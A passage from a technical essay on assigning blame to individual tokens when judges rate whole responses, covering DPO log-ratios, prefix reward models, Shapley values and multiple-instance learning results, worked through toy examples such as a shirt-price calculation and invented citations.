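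Σ_a π(a | h) [Q(h, a) − β log(π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h))]

A standard calculation gives the solution:

π*(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) exp((Q(h, a) − V*(h)) / β)

where V*(h) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | h) exp(Q(h, a) / β), the amount that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy thus starts from the reference probabilities and raises those of tokens with a high Q. Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives

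β log(π*(a | h) / π_ref(a | h)) = s(h, a) + V*(ha) − V*(h)

The right-hand side is the formula for potential shaping, with V* as the potential function. Over a whole response, the log-ratios sum to r(x, y) − V*(x). DPO substitutes this sum for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so V*(x) cancels, and developers can train the model without knowing s or V*.

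The derivation started from an arbitrary choice of s, but the result doesn't depend on it. Suppose we replace s(h, a) with the equivalent score s(h, a) + Φ(ha) − Φ(h). The total still to come after h then falls by Φ(h), so V*(h) falls by the same amount, and the two changes cancel in the log-ratio. Another way to see this is that the best policy writes a whole response with probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

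where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. The probabilities of whole responses determine those of each next token. The log-ratio is therefore unique once the whole-response rewards, the reference model and β are fixed. Even the unknown constant for each prompt doesn't matter, because Z(x) absorbs it.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that each set of token rewards corresponds to exactly one Q function. This doesn't mean that the token rewards can be recovered from preferences, because adding the same number to all of a network's raw outputs at one prefix leaves its probabilities unchanged but implies a different Q function and different token rewards.

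### What a positive or negative log-ratio means

The value behind the log-ratio isn't the ordinary average. Yuan and colleagues proved that the running sum of log-ratios up to prefix h equals

β log E[exp(r(x, y) / β)]

where E is the average over the reference model's completions of h, and r is the reward that the log-ratios themselves define. This exponential average gives extra weight to the best completions. As β grows, it approaches the ordinary average, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the reward of the best possible completion. If the reference model behaves like the original policy in the example, the two starts get these scores:

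| β | Score of "a" | Score of "b" |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| 1 | −0.32 | +0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the blame for "a" depends on β, a setting unrelated to the judge's opinion of "a". Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05 because it worked well in practice. They argue that a value between the average and the maximum may be more accurate than either, because the average is too low when a weak model often fails to finish a promising solution, and the maximum is too optimistic. That is plausible, but the bounds don't show which value between them is right.

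*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) shows that the same value can be calculated from completions by either the reference model or the optimal policy. With the reference model's completions, the formula gives more weight to high rewards, as above. With the optimal policy's completions, the formula is −β log E[exp(−r(x, y) / β)], which gives more weight to low rewards. In the example with β = 1, both formulas give a value of 0.30 after "a". Either policy's completions can therefore be used with the matching formula, but the result still depends on the choice of reference model. If the reference model had already learned to recover from "a", both starts would score 0 for every β.

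Zero isn't a neutral score either, because the average log-ratio of the reference model's own tokens is negative wherever the two models differ, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. With β = 1, the scores of "a" and "b" average −0.04. A slightly negative score therefore doesn't indicate a fault. Credit is also limited, because a token that the reference model already writes with 95% probability can gain at most about 0.05β, even if it is essential to the response. Yuan and colleagues observe something similar about good steps to which both models give high probability.

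The identity applies to any two language models, even if neither was trained on preference labels, because its proof uses only the fact that a model's next-token probabilities add up to 1. It makes token scores consistent with the reward implied by the two models, but only training can connect that reward to what people prefer.

### When training has seen only one pair

The uniqueness result assumes that the rewards of all possible responses are known, but a preference dataset covers very few of those responses. For example, in *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) had a model write five responses to each prompt and kept only the highest- and lowest-ranked ones as a training pair.

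In a two-token example, the first token is A or B and the second is C or D. The reference model gives every option a probability of one half, β is 1, and 73% of judges prefer AC to BD. One trained model fits this preference rate exactly by raising the probability of A to 73% and leaving the second token's probabilities unchanged. Another fits it exactly by raising the probability of C to 73% instead, with the first token's probabilities unchanged.

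| Response | Total if training changes the first token | Total if training changes the second token |
|---|---|---|
| AC | +0.38 | +0.38 |
| BD | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| AD | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| BC | −0.62 | +0.38 |

Both models have the same DPO loss on the only pair in the data, but the first assigns the blame to B and the second to D. More comparisons of finished responses can resolve this disagreement, unlike the one caused by potential shaping. The first model predicts that 73% of judges will prefer AD to BC, and the second predicts 27%. Real datasets lack these comparisons, so what the network learned from other prompts has to substitute for them.

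Rafailov and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then compared correct summaries with versions to which they had added errors. In one summary, about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. When they coloured each token by its log-ratio, both errors stood out, and the log-ratios of the other tokens changed little. The model still marked "management" after marking "250k", which makes sense if each error makes a summary worse. Under a strict one-fault rule, the first error would have made the whole summary bad, so the second would not have lowered the expected result any further.

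The demonstration consists of three such pairs, shown as coloured text. Rafailov and colleagues didn't measure how often the method misses errors or marks correct tokens as errors, and they call for a larger study. The errors in these pairs also flatly contradicted the posts, so the examples don't show whether the scores would reveal subtler errors.

Other examples are less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows one pair of responses in which DPO gave nearly uniform scores to all tokens, although several wrong tokens, such as "13", scored lower. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to write database queries. In one query that wouldn't run, the DPO model gave an exceptionally high score to a wrong token that never appeared in its training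 data. These are single cases too, but the A, B, C, D example gives reason to fear the second kind of error, since a token absent from the data gets its score entirely from generalisation.

That generalisation depends on exact wording. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), DPO training can lower the score of a response that means much the same as a preferred one if the two share few tokens. Zhao and colleagues also found that the tokens with the largest log-ratios early in DPO training overlapped only partly with those at the end. In a separate run, where their own method learned a weight for each token, 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Log-ratios fluctuated most where the reference model was unsure of the next token. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that potential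 shaping allows other scores, and they treat the log-ratio as a convention that is reproducible for a fixed pair of models. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) likewise describes the score only as the local deviation between the trained model and the reference model.

### Letting prefixes inherit the label

The reward model that Rashid and colleagues trained on prefixes with inherited labels follows another convention. Let R(h) be its score for prefix h. By their Lemma 2, with unlimited data, R(h₁) − R(h₂) is the log-odds that a response beginning with h₁ beats one beginning with h₂, because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The scores therefore reflect how responses in the dataset turn out, and the policy is whatever wrote those responses. In the earlier example, suppose a judge always prefers a good ending to a bad one and flips a coin between equals. Responses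 that start with "a" then beat those that start with "b" 20% of the time, so the score of "a" is 1.39 lower. If the language model learned to recover after "a", a reward model trained on its new responses would score the two prefixes equally.

The lemma assumes a sufficiently expressive reward model, but even a flexible network may not satisfy this assumption. Suppose a safe prefix always leads to a response worth 0, while a risky prefix leads to one worth 3 or −3 with equal chance. Each beats the other half the time, so the model must give them equal scores. But against a third prefix that always leads to a response worth 1, the safe prefix wins 27% of the time and the risky one wins 45%. Averaging over different endings doesn't preserve the Bradley-Terry formula, so no single score per prefix can reproduce all three percentages, and the model can only approximate them.

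These scores are also hard to use for token blame because the training loss compares only prefixes of equal length. Adding 5 to the score of every ten-token prefix, for example, would not change the loss. Since ha is one token longer than h, the difference between R(ha) and R(h) is known only up to a constant for each position. We can still tell which of two next tokens has better prospects, which is enough for guided generation, but not whether either token improved on the prefix.

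Theorem 3 describes the cost for generation. To guide a language model, Rashid and colleagues multiply the reference probability of each next token by exp(R(ha) / β) and rescale the results. They proved that the resulting probability is proportional to

πᵢ(ha) / πᵢ₋₁(h)

where πᵢ is the best policy for rewards given to the first i tokens, and πᵢ₋₁ is the best policy for rewards given to the first i − 1. A single policy for whole responses would have consistent probabilities at every length, but these two policies generally disagree about the first i − 1 tokens. In effect, the target changes slightly with every token.

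R(h) would match the single best policy for whole responses only if it were the exponential average over all completions of h. The number of completions grows exponentially with length, so Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch to keep the method practical.

### Sharing out the reward model's score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, apply them to text by treating the parts of a response as the participants. Imagine adding the parts one at a time in a random order and recording how much each changes the score when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

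φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that excludes part i, where n is the number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the score of a text that contains only the parts in S. The shares add up to the score of the full response, parts that contribute equally get equal shares, and a part that never changes the score gets nothing. This is the only division that has these properties and also gives each part the sum of its separate shares when two scores are added.

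Suppose the shirt response has only two parts, "12" and "28", and that either or both of these wrong numbers bring the score to −4. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the numbers can be added. The first number added gets the full −4 and the other gets 0, so each gets −2 on average. The change in expected result would instead put all the blame on "12", because it comes first in the response. Shapley values also depend on later text. If the response had ended correctly with "30", "12" would have received the full −4, even though its prefix was the same.

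The division is unique only for a given v, and people's judgments don't determine v. Cao and colleagues replace the missing parts with spaces and score what is left with the reward model. No judge has compared such texts, so two reward models that agree on every finished response can score them differently. Suppose a second reward model also gives −4 to the full response and to "12" alone, but only −1 to "28" alone. The shares become −3.5 for "12" and −0.5 for "28". Each division is correct for its own reward model, but we can't determine from the calculation which one applies to the judge.

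The sign of a share can also be arbitrary. Cao and colleagues set the value of the empty text to 0, but preference labels don't determine the zero point of the rewards. In the first version of the example, if we add 5 to every score except the empty text's, no comparison changes, but the shares of "12" and "28" go from −2 each to +0.5 each, so both wrong numbers get credit.

Cao and colleagues mention a better option in principle, which is to keep the parts in S and have the language model fill in the rest. The reward model would then score only complete responses, the kind of text that people compare. Even the simpler version takes a lot of computation, since 20 parts have more than a million subsets. They therefore group tokens into phrases or sentences and approximate the calculation by treating distant groups as single blocks.

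### Two judges, the same blame

Suppose one judge checks every number in the shirt response and another reads only the final price. The model writes "10" and then "30" in 95% of its responses, and "12" and then "28" in the rest. Both judges accept the correct version and reject the other, but the second judge rejects it only because of "28".

The change in expected result is the same for both judges. As before, "12" gets −0.95 and "28" gets 0. Log-ratios and inherited labels also put the difference at "12", because the judges agree on every response the model writes. A Shapley calculation could in principle distinguish the judges, but only if the reward model correctly predicted how each would react to a text with one number missing.

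This blame is useful for training because both judges will be more satisfied if the model writes "12" less often, whichever number they disliked. Log-ratios and Shapley shares can serve as training rewards for similar reasons. But a developer who reads the −0.95 as a record of what the second judge disliked will misidentify the number that judge disliked.

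## If one fault spoils the response: when faults can be found

To find out which number a judge disliked, we need the hidden fault labels, not a way of dividing up a score. We first assume that the one-fault rule holds and that a judge labels each response as faulty or clean (free of faults) without comparing it to another.

A clean label is far more informative than a faulty one. If a 200-token response is labeled clean, all 200 tokens are harmless. If it is labeled faulty, the label rules out only one of the 2²⁰⁰ ways to divide the tokens into faults and harmless tokens, the one with no faults. *On Learning from Ambiguous Information* (Auer, 1998) describes positive bags (here, faulty responses) as ambiguous for this reason. *Multi-Instance Learning* (Ray, Scott and Blockeel, 2007) points out that every instance in a positive bag may be positive.

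The evidence that a token is a fault is therefore mostly indirect. A fault appears in faulty responses and never in clean ones, and we have to hope that harmless tokens don't follow the same pattern.

### One token from each response

The oldest general method turns this into an ordinary learning problem by picking one token at random from each response and giving it the response's label. A fault always gets the correct label, because any response that contains it is faulty, but a harmless token gets the wrong label whenever its response contains a fault. Learning theorists call this one-sided noise, since only harmless tokens are mislabeled.

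Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, proved that any family of rules that an algorithm can learn despite one-sided random noise is also learnable from bags. Their result requires every instance in every bag to be an independent draw from the same distribution. Let p be the probability that a token is harmless and r the number of tokens in a response. A harmless token then gets the correct label only if the other r − 1 tokens are harmless too, which has probability

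pʳ⁻¹

Every harmless token has the same probability of getting the wrong label, so the noise is uniform. That probability depends heavily on the length of the response and on how common faults are. In 500-token responses, about 61% of harmless tokens get the correct label if one token in 1,000 is a fault, but fewer than 1% do if one in 100 is.

Text doesn't satisfy the independence requirement. Each token depends on the earlier ones, and an answer about a shirt uses different words from an answer about the French Revolution. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) considers even approximate independence implausible for bags in general, because a bag usually describes a complex object with internal structure.

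But dropping the requirement altogether makes learning very hard. Auer, Long and Srinivasan proved in 1997 that no efficient algorithm can learn even simple box-shaped rules from arbitrary bags, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Auer then assumed independence to avoid this obstacle.

### The conditions that make faults stand out

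Doran and Ray found a weaker assumption that is enough. They treat a bag as a probability distribution over instances. In the case of text, we draw a response B and then draw a token x from it. Let F(B) be 1 if the response is faulty and 0 if it is clean, and let f(x) be 1 if the token is a fault and 0 if it is harmless. Their model has four conditions:

1. The overall probability of drawing x is the average of P(x | B) over all responses.
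2. If f(x) = 1, then P(F(B) = 0 | x) = 0.
3. If f(x) = 0, then P(F(B) = 0 | x) ≥ γ, where γ is greater than 0.
4. If F(B) = 1, then P(f(x) = 1 | B) ≥ π.

Condition 1 only describes the two-step draw. Condition 2 is the one-fault rule, since it means faults never appear in clean responses. Condition 3, the most important, requires every harmless token to come from a clean response at least a fraction γ of the time. Condition 4 sets a minimum share of faults in each faulty response.

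We don't need condition 4 to find faults, and π can be 0. A judge might reject a response for leaving out a warning, even if nothing it says is wrong. Its harmless tokens then get one more wrong label, which only lowers γ.

Blum and Kalai's setting is a special case with γ = pʳ⁻¹ and π = 1/r. In the general model, the tokens of a response can depend on each other in any way that keeps γ above 0. The draws are still independent because we draw only one token from each response.

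Now let c(x) be the probability that a response is faulty, given that we drew x from it:

c(x) = P(F(B) = 1 | x)

Condition 2 implies that c(x) = 1 for every fault, and condition 3 implies that c(x) is at most 1 − γ for every harmless token, so sorting the tokens by c(x) ranks every fault above every harmless token. We can estimate c(x) without knowing any token's label, because it depends only on how often tokens like x come from faulty responses.

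### How much context belongs to a token

The argument assumes that x is either always a fault or always harmless. The token "12" by itself is neither, because whether it is correct depends on the tokens before it. It would appear in clean responses as well as faulty ones, which breaks condition 2.

Including the whole prefix in x solves that problem, but then every token after the first fault has that fault in its prefix, so it can never appear with that prefix in a clean response. In "25% of 40 is 12, so it costs 28 dollars", the harmless words "so it costs" would have c(x) = 1, just like "12". With whole prefixes, c(x) is the chance that a response with this beginning turns out faulty. If all responses have the same length, this is exactly 1 − V, where V is the chance that the response turns out good. This brings us back to the change in expected result.

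So x needs enough context to determine whether it is a fault, but not so much that harmless instances no longer recur in clean responses. Short phrases can meet both requirements, since "25% of 40 is 12" is false wherever it appears and the harmless "so it costs" appears in many correct answers. A suitable context is harder to choose for a contradiction between the first paragraph and the fourth, because any context long enough to show the contradiction also includes a lot of harmless text.

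### The amount of data and the problem of the threshold

Doran and Ray's Theorem 1 gives the number of labelled tokens, one from each response, that is sufficient to learn the fault labels:

O( (1/(εγ)) · (VC log(1/(εγ)) + log(1/δ)) )

ε is the acceptable share of misclassified tokens, and δ is the acceptable chance that learning fails. VC is the VC dimension of the family of rules being considered, which is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible way. The O means the formula omits a constant factor, so it shows how the requirement grows but not the actual number. If γ halves, the requirement roughly doubles.

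The target for ε has to be strict. If one token in 1,000 is a fault, a rule that labels every token harmless has an error of only 0.001 but finds no faults.

The proof relies on a theorem about one-sided noise that Simon published in 2012. The learner picks, from the rules that flag no token in a clean response, the one that flags the most tokens in faulty responses. Finding this rule is NP-hard for some families of rules, so the theorem bounds the amount of data the learner needs but not its computing time.

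Ordinary training is enough to rank tokens. Suppose we train a model h with squared error to predict the response's label from a single token x. The best possible prediction is c(x). If h(x) is within γ/2 of c(x) for both a fault and a harmless token, then the fault scores at least 1 − γ/2 and the harmless token scores at most 1 − γ + γ/2 = 1 − γ/2, so the model can't rank the harmless token above the fault.

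If the average squared difference between h and c is below e, standard inequalities show that h misses by more than γ/2 on less than a fraction 2√e/γ of tokens. In the worst case, all these misses fall on the rarer kind of token. If faults are the rarer kind, with a share of 1 − p, the probability that a random harmless token outranks a random fault is therefore less than

2√e / (γ(1 − p))

From this, their Theorem 4 gives a sample bound that grows with the fourth power of 1/(εγ(1 − p)), where ε is now the acceptable probability of a wrong order. Halving γ multiplies the bound by about 16. This is only an upper bound, but rare faults in long responses are clearly an unfavourable case.

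A good ranking also doesn't provide a cutoff between faulty and harmless tokens. A threshold of 1 − γ/2 would separate them, but Doran and Ray note that γ is usually unknown. A developer could therefore use the ranking to decide which passages to check first, but not to tell whether a response contains any faults.

### Results on 55 datasets

Doran and Ray tested the prediction about ranking on 55 datasets of molecules, images, text and birdsong. They gave every instance its bag's label, trained an ordinary support vector machine (a type of classifier) on those labels, and compared it with four versions designed for bags. For 45 of the datasets they also had true instance labels, which they used only to test the methods.

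Ranking was measured by the probability that a random positive instance scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On average, the ordinary method ranked first of the five at ordering instances. At ordering bags, it was statistically tied with the best methods. These results fit the theory. They seem to conflict with the musk experiments, where algorithms that ignored the bags did badly, partly because those experiments measured accuracy, which, unlike ranking, requires a threshold.

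The text results are more mixed than the average suggests. The ordinary method ranked instances best on ten of the 20 newsgroup datasets, with scores as high as 0.98. But it scored below 0.75 on six others, including one score of 0.454, which is worse than guessing. One of the versions designed for bags, mi-SVM, scored above 0.90 on all six. The bag labels evidently contained enough information to rank those instances, but the ordinary method failed to use it.

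Doran and Ray take their results as evidence that γ is above 0 in many real problems. This is easy to believe for photographs, where the background often appears without the object of interest. It is less certain for a language model, which tends to repeat the same patterns.

### A harmless phrase that occurs only beside a fault

Suppose a model writes "a landmark study found" before every citation it invents and nowhere else. The phrase is harmless, and a judge would accept it before a real citation. But every response that contains it is faulty, so c(x) = 1 for both the phrase and the invented citation.

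As with the spoon and the fork, no amount of this data can show whether the fault is the citation, the phrase or both. In Doran and Ray's conditions, γ is 0, so the sample bound in Theorem 1 becomes infinite.

According to Doran and Ray, the same pattern explains the hardness result from 1997. That proof starts with a logical formula that is true if any of its clauses is true. Each assignment of true or false to the formula's variables becomes a bag, with one instance for each clause. An instance is positive if its clause is true under that assignment. If an assignment makes one clause true and another false, the false clause's instance is negative, but it occurs only in that assignment's bag, which is positive, so it never appears in a negative bag. Doran and Ray conclude that the difficulty comes from γ = 0 and not from arbitrary bags as such.

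If the phrase occasionally introduced a real citation in a clean response, one such response would be enough to show that the phrase itself is not a fault. But if only 1% of the phrase's appearances were in clean responses, we would need about 300 appearances for a 95% chance of seeing it in a clean response.

This shortcut also requires a judge who never misses a fault. If a judge overlooks one invented citation and labels the response clean, the citation appears to be harmless. The ranking is less sensitive to such mistakes, but they can still place a harmless phrase above a real fault. If judges miss a particular fault 10% of the time, its observed c(x) falls to 0.9, and a harmless phrase with a c(x) of 0.95 ranks above it.

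### Predicting the label without finding the fault

Many guarantees in multiple instance learning concern only the labels of bags. Sabato and Tishby proved a very general one, which allows any dependence between the instances and any known rule for combining their labels. If the rules for single instances have VC dimension d, and no bag has more than r instances, then the VC dimension for bags is at most

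max{16, 2d log₂(2er)}

where e is about 2.718. For d = 10 and responses of up to 500 tokens, the bound is 228. Doubling the length to 1,000 tokens raises it only to 248. The number of labelled responses needed for good predictions therefore grows slowly with their length.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose we have m responses with at most rm tokens in total. Two rules that label some response differently must also label some token differently. So the rules can't produce more patterns of response labels than patterns of token labels, and a standard lemma limits the number of token patterns to (erm/d)ᵈ. Labeling the responses in every possible way would require 2ᵐ patterns, which soon exceeds this limit as m increases.

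This argument does not identify the instance that made a bag positive. Sabato and Tishby give a counterexample in which every bag contains one positive and one negative instance. All bags are positive, so a learner that always answers "positive" labels every bag correctly without learning anything about the instances.

The implication does hold in the other direction, from instances to bags. Doran and Ray proved that if a rule misclassifies a fraction ε of instances, applying it to bags of up to r instances misclassifies at most a fraction rε of the bags. A rule that is wrong about one token in 10,000 is therefore wrong about at most 5% of 500-token responses.

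*Weak to Strong Learning from Aggregate Labels* (Makhija and Saket, 2024) found a further gap between bags and single items. Boosting builds an accurate classifier out of poor ones by training a classifier, giving more weight to the examples it got wrong, training another, and finally combining them all. With ordinary labels, boosting works as long as, for every possible weighting of the examples, some classifier does slightly better than chance.

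Makhija and Saket proved that this can fail for bags of only two instances. They constructed a set of bags in which, under every weighting, some instance classifier gets nearly two thirds of the bag labels right. But no instance classifier of any kind gets more than three quarters right on the unweighted set.

The instances are the points on a circle. Each positive bag is a pair of points almost opposite each other, and each negative bag is a pair very close together. There are equally many bags of each kind. If the negative bags have at least two thirds of the weight, calling every point negative gives an accuracy of at least two thirds. Otherwise, we can cut the circle in half at random and call one half positive. The points in a positive bag usually fall on different sides of the cut, so this gets nearly all the positive bags right, along with about half of the negative ones. The expected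 accuracy is again about two thirds or more.

No classifier does much better. Suppose a classifier calls a fraction z of the points positive. It then gets at most 1 − z of the negative bags right and at most 2z of the positive ones. The average of these two bounds is highest at z = 1/2, where it is 3/4.

These bags don't obey the one-fault rule. Every point on the circle belongs to some negative bag, so under the rule every point, and therefore every bag, would be negative, but half the bags are positive. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out boosting when the rule holds exactly. It does show that repeatedly reweighting the responses can yield a token classifier that beats chance every time, even when no fault labels would explain the judgments. Makhija and Saket leave open whether some method other than boosting could turn weak classifiers into a strong one under the one-fault rule.

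### What changes when judges only compare

A preference label doesn't guarantee that either response is free of faults, so it never establishes that a given token is faultless. One approach is to treat each comparison as a noisy label for the two responses. *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons* (Feng, Shu and colleagues, 2020) trains a classifier for single items from pairs in which one item is more likely to be positive than the other, and links this problem to learning from noisy labels. In RLHF, the items in each pair are whole responses, so this method would give us a classifier for responses but wouldn't locate the faults within them.

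This original calculation uses invented proportions to show how much of the ranking argument still holds. Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt are faulty, and a judge compares two randomly chosen responses. The judge always prefers a clean response to a faulty one and otherwise tosses a coin.

Both responses are faulty in a quarter of comparisons, so a quarter of winners contain a fault. Half the time, a faulty response is paired with a clean one and loses. The other half of the time, it is paired with another faulty response and loses half of those comparisons. It therefore loses 75% of the time, and by the same reasoning a clean response loses 25% of the time.

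For a token x that appears in faulty responses with probability c(x), the chance that its response loses is

0.75 c(x) + 0.25 (1 − c(x)) = 0.25 + 0.5 c(x)

| Token or phrase | Appearances in faulty responses | Its response loses |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | 100% | 75% |
| A harmless phrase found only beside the fault | 100% | 75% |
| A harmless phrase often found beside the fault | 80% | 65% |
| A harmless token unrelated to faults | 50% | 50% |
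| A harmless phrase typical of careful answers | 20% | 35% |

The loss rate rises with c(x), so sorting tokens by how often their responses lose gives the same order as sorting them by c(x). Faults still rank above every harmless token as long as γ is above 0, but the gap is half as large because c(x) has half the weight.

The method behind Theorem 1 no longer works. It considers only rules that flag nothing in a clean response, and the closest thing available to a clean response is a winner. Since a quarter of winners contain a fault, a rule that flags nothing in any winner would soon have to leave faults unflagged.

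Even when comparisons preserve the ranking, they require more data than separate labels. For the phrase that appears in faulty responses 80% of the time, 14 appearances with separate labels from a reliable judge give a better than 95% chance of seeing it in a clean response, which would rule it out as the fault. With comparisons, we have to distinguish the phrase's 65% loss rate from the fault's 75%, which takes about 170 appearances of each before the expected gap is twice its standard error. Careless judges narrow the gap further. If they pick the wrong response at random 20% of the time, the fault's loss rate falls from 75% to 65% and the phrase's from 65% to 59%.

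The calculation covers a single prompt, and combining prompts can upset the order. If a fraction q of the responses to a prompt are faulty, the loss rate becomes

(1 − q)/2 + c(x)/2

On a hard prompt, where 90% of responses are faulty, a response with a fault is usually compared with another faulty one, so it loses only 55% of the time. On an easy prompt, where 10% are faulty, responses containing a harmless phrase lose 60% of the time if 30% of them are faulty. A method that pooled the two prompts would rank the harmless phrase as worse than the fault. To prevent this, it has to compare loss rates within each prompt or correct for how often the model fails on each one.

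No correction can separate the phrase "a landmark study found" from the invented citation, because every response in the data that contains one also contains the other. These responses lose 75% of the time. More comparisons of this kind would measure that rate more precisely, but telling the two apart requires a response that contains only one of them.

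## Other rules for combining parts into a judgment

Not every judge follows the one-fault rule. A reader may forgive one typo but not five, or reject an answer for leaving out a warning even though every sentence in it is true. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, collected the other aggregation rules that researchers have used. They complain that papers often leave the assumed rule unclear. This omission is serious for token blame, because the same labels can imply that different tokens are at fault under different rules.

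### Counting, averaging and picking out one part

Weidmann and colleagues published three of the rules as a series in 2003. Foulds and Frank explain them with harder versions of the locksmith's door. Under the several-concepts rule, the door has several different locks, and the key chain must hold a key for each. Under the threshold rule, the door can have several copies of a lock, and each copy uses up a key, so the chain needs enough keys of each type. The count-range rule adds a jailer who turns away anyone with too many keys of one type.

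In the table, nₖ is the number of parts of kind k in a response. The last two rules don't belong to Weidmann's series.

| Rule | Condition | A judgment it could describe | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several concepts | nₖ ≥ 1 for every required kind | Medical advice is good if it gives a dose and a warning | Which of the two a bad answer lacks |
| Threshold | nₖ ≥ tₖ for every required kind | A text is bad if it has at least three typos | Whether an accepted text has any typos |
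| Count range | tₖ ≤ nₖ ≤ zₖ for every required kind | An explanation is good if it has one to three examples | Whether a bad one has too few or too many |
| Average | The label depends on the mean over all parts | How friendly an email sounds | Whether one part is very unfriendly or many are slightly so |
| Single responsible part | The label is the score of one unknown part | An essay gets the grade of its weakest argument | Which part set the grade, and how good the others are |

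Each of the first three rules is a special case of the next. The one-fault rule is the simplest case, with "bad" as the label to explain and faults as the only required kind. In theory, a learner built for the count-range rule can also handle data from any of the simpler rules. This flexibility helps the learner predict judgments but makes blame harder to assign, because each extra rule it allows is another possible explanation of the same labels.

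The several-concepts rule also raises a problem that no choice of token scores can solve. If medical advice is bad because it lacks a warning, none of its tokens is to blame, but a dense reward model still has to assign the low score to some of them. The count-range rule has a similar problem when a response contains too many of something. If an explanation has four examples and the limit is three, deleting any one of them would fix it.

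Under the threshold rule, a response can be labeled good even if some of its parts are faulty. A text with two typos passes, so typos appear in good responses as well as bad ones. The one-fault theorems assume that good responses contain no faults.

The averaging rule gives every part an equal say:

P(good | response) = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ

where n is the number of parts and pᵢ is the probability that part i is good. A weighted version lets some parts count for more. In its yes-or-no form, the response is good if

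Σᵢ wᵢ (pᵢ − 0.5) ≥ 0

where wᵢ is the weight of part i. Only the product of the two factors matters. A part with weight 1 and p = 0.1 has the same effect as a part with weight 4 and p = 0.4, since both contribute −0.4. The first is almost certainly bad but the judge hardly cares about it, while the second is nearly neutral and the judge cares a lot. The judgments can't separate these cases.

The rule with a single responsible part comes from multiple instance regression, where the labels are numbers. *Generalization and Learnability in Multiple Instance Regression* (Applebaum, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and Giri, 2024) proved the first error bounds for it. If the bags are independent random draws, a model with low error on the sampled bags very probably has low error on the underlying instance labels too. But it is NP-hard to find a linear model whose loss is below a certain constant, even when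 each bag has only two instances and some linear model fits every label perfectly.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose judges label emails to customers as good or bad, and three phrases might matter.

| Phrases in the email | Label | Faults under rule 1 | Faults under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Good | 0 | 0 |
| "to be honest" | Good | 0 | 1 |
| "as everyone knows" | Good | 0 | 1 |
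| Both of these and "the offer ends in May" | Bad | 1 | 2 |

Under rule 1, a single fault makes an email bad, and the only fault is the wrong date. Under rule 2, the date is correct, the other two phrases are minor faults, and the judge forgives one but not two. Both rules fit every label, but no phrase is a fault under both.

A researcher who assumes the one-fault rule will conclude from these labels that the date is the only fault, because the other two phrases also occur in good emails. That conclusion is wrong if the judge follows rule 2. A researcher who assumes that two faults are needed can't determine which phrases are faults, since they could be any two of the phrases or all three. An email with the first two phrases and no date would distinguish the rules, because it is good under rule 1 and bad under rule 2. If the language model never writes such an email, collecting more labels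 won't show which rule the judge follows.

Good predictions don't show that a rule is right either. Foulds and Frank note that several methods did very well on the musk data without following the standard rule, even though the rule's inventors had considered it essential for that problem.

### When the rule is known

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) works out which aggregation rules σ allow a learner to recover hidden labels. A bag has M items with hidden labels y₁, …, y_M, and the only label the learner sees is σ(y₁, …, y_M). In one example, the items are images of handwritten digits and the only label is the sum of the digits.

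They looked for rules that work whatever the distribution of items, including the worst case, in which every item is identical. If the true label is y and the learner believes it is y′, the mistake will come to light only if the two labels give different results. The condition is therefore

σ(y, y, …, y) ≠ σ(y′, y′, …, y′) whenever y ≠ y′

Wang and colleagues call this M-unambiguity. They proved that it is necessary and sufficient if the items are independent draws from one distribution and some available classifier fits the data perfectly. Sums meet the condition. The rule "exactly one of the two items is positive" doesn't, because a pair of positives and a pair of negatives both give "no". Under this rule, a classifier that gets every item wrong still predicts every bag correctly.

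The one-fault rule passes the test, since a response made up entirely of faults is bad and one with no faults is good. The rule that allows up to two typos also passes if responses have at least three parts. The rule that requires one to three examples fails for longer responses, because ten sentences that are all examples get the same bad label as ten sentences with no examples.

Passing the test doesn't make learning cheap. The number of bags that guarantees an item error below ε grows with

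c^(2M−2) / ε^M

where c is the number of possible labels. For two labels, ten items and an error of 10%, this factor is about 2.6 quadrillion. It falls to 1/ε, or 10, if there is also a position in the bag where changing the label always changes the result. Sums have this property, but the one-fault rule doesn't, because one more fault makes no difference to a response that already has one. These are guarantees for the worst distribution, so favourable data may need far fewer bags.

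If the items are of different kinds, mistakes can also cancel. Suppose one classifier reads the first digit, which is always 1, and another reads the second, which is always 7. If they read 7 and 1 instead, the sum is still 8, so no amount of data can reveal the two errors. Moving blame from "12" to "28" in the shirt example has the same effect. To exclude such cases, Wang and colleagues assume each classifier is right at least some of the time. Even then, a learner can't tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign if both digits are always 2, since 2 + 2 = 2 × 2.

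### When the rule is unknown

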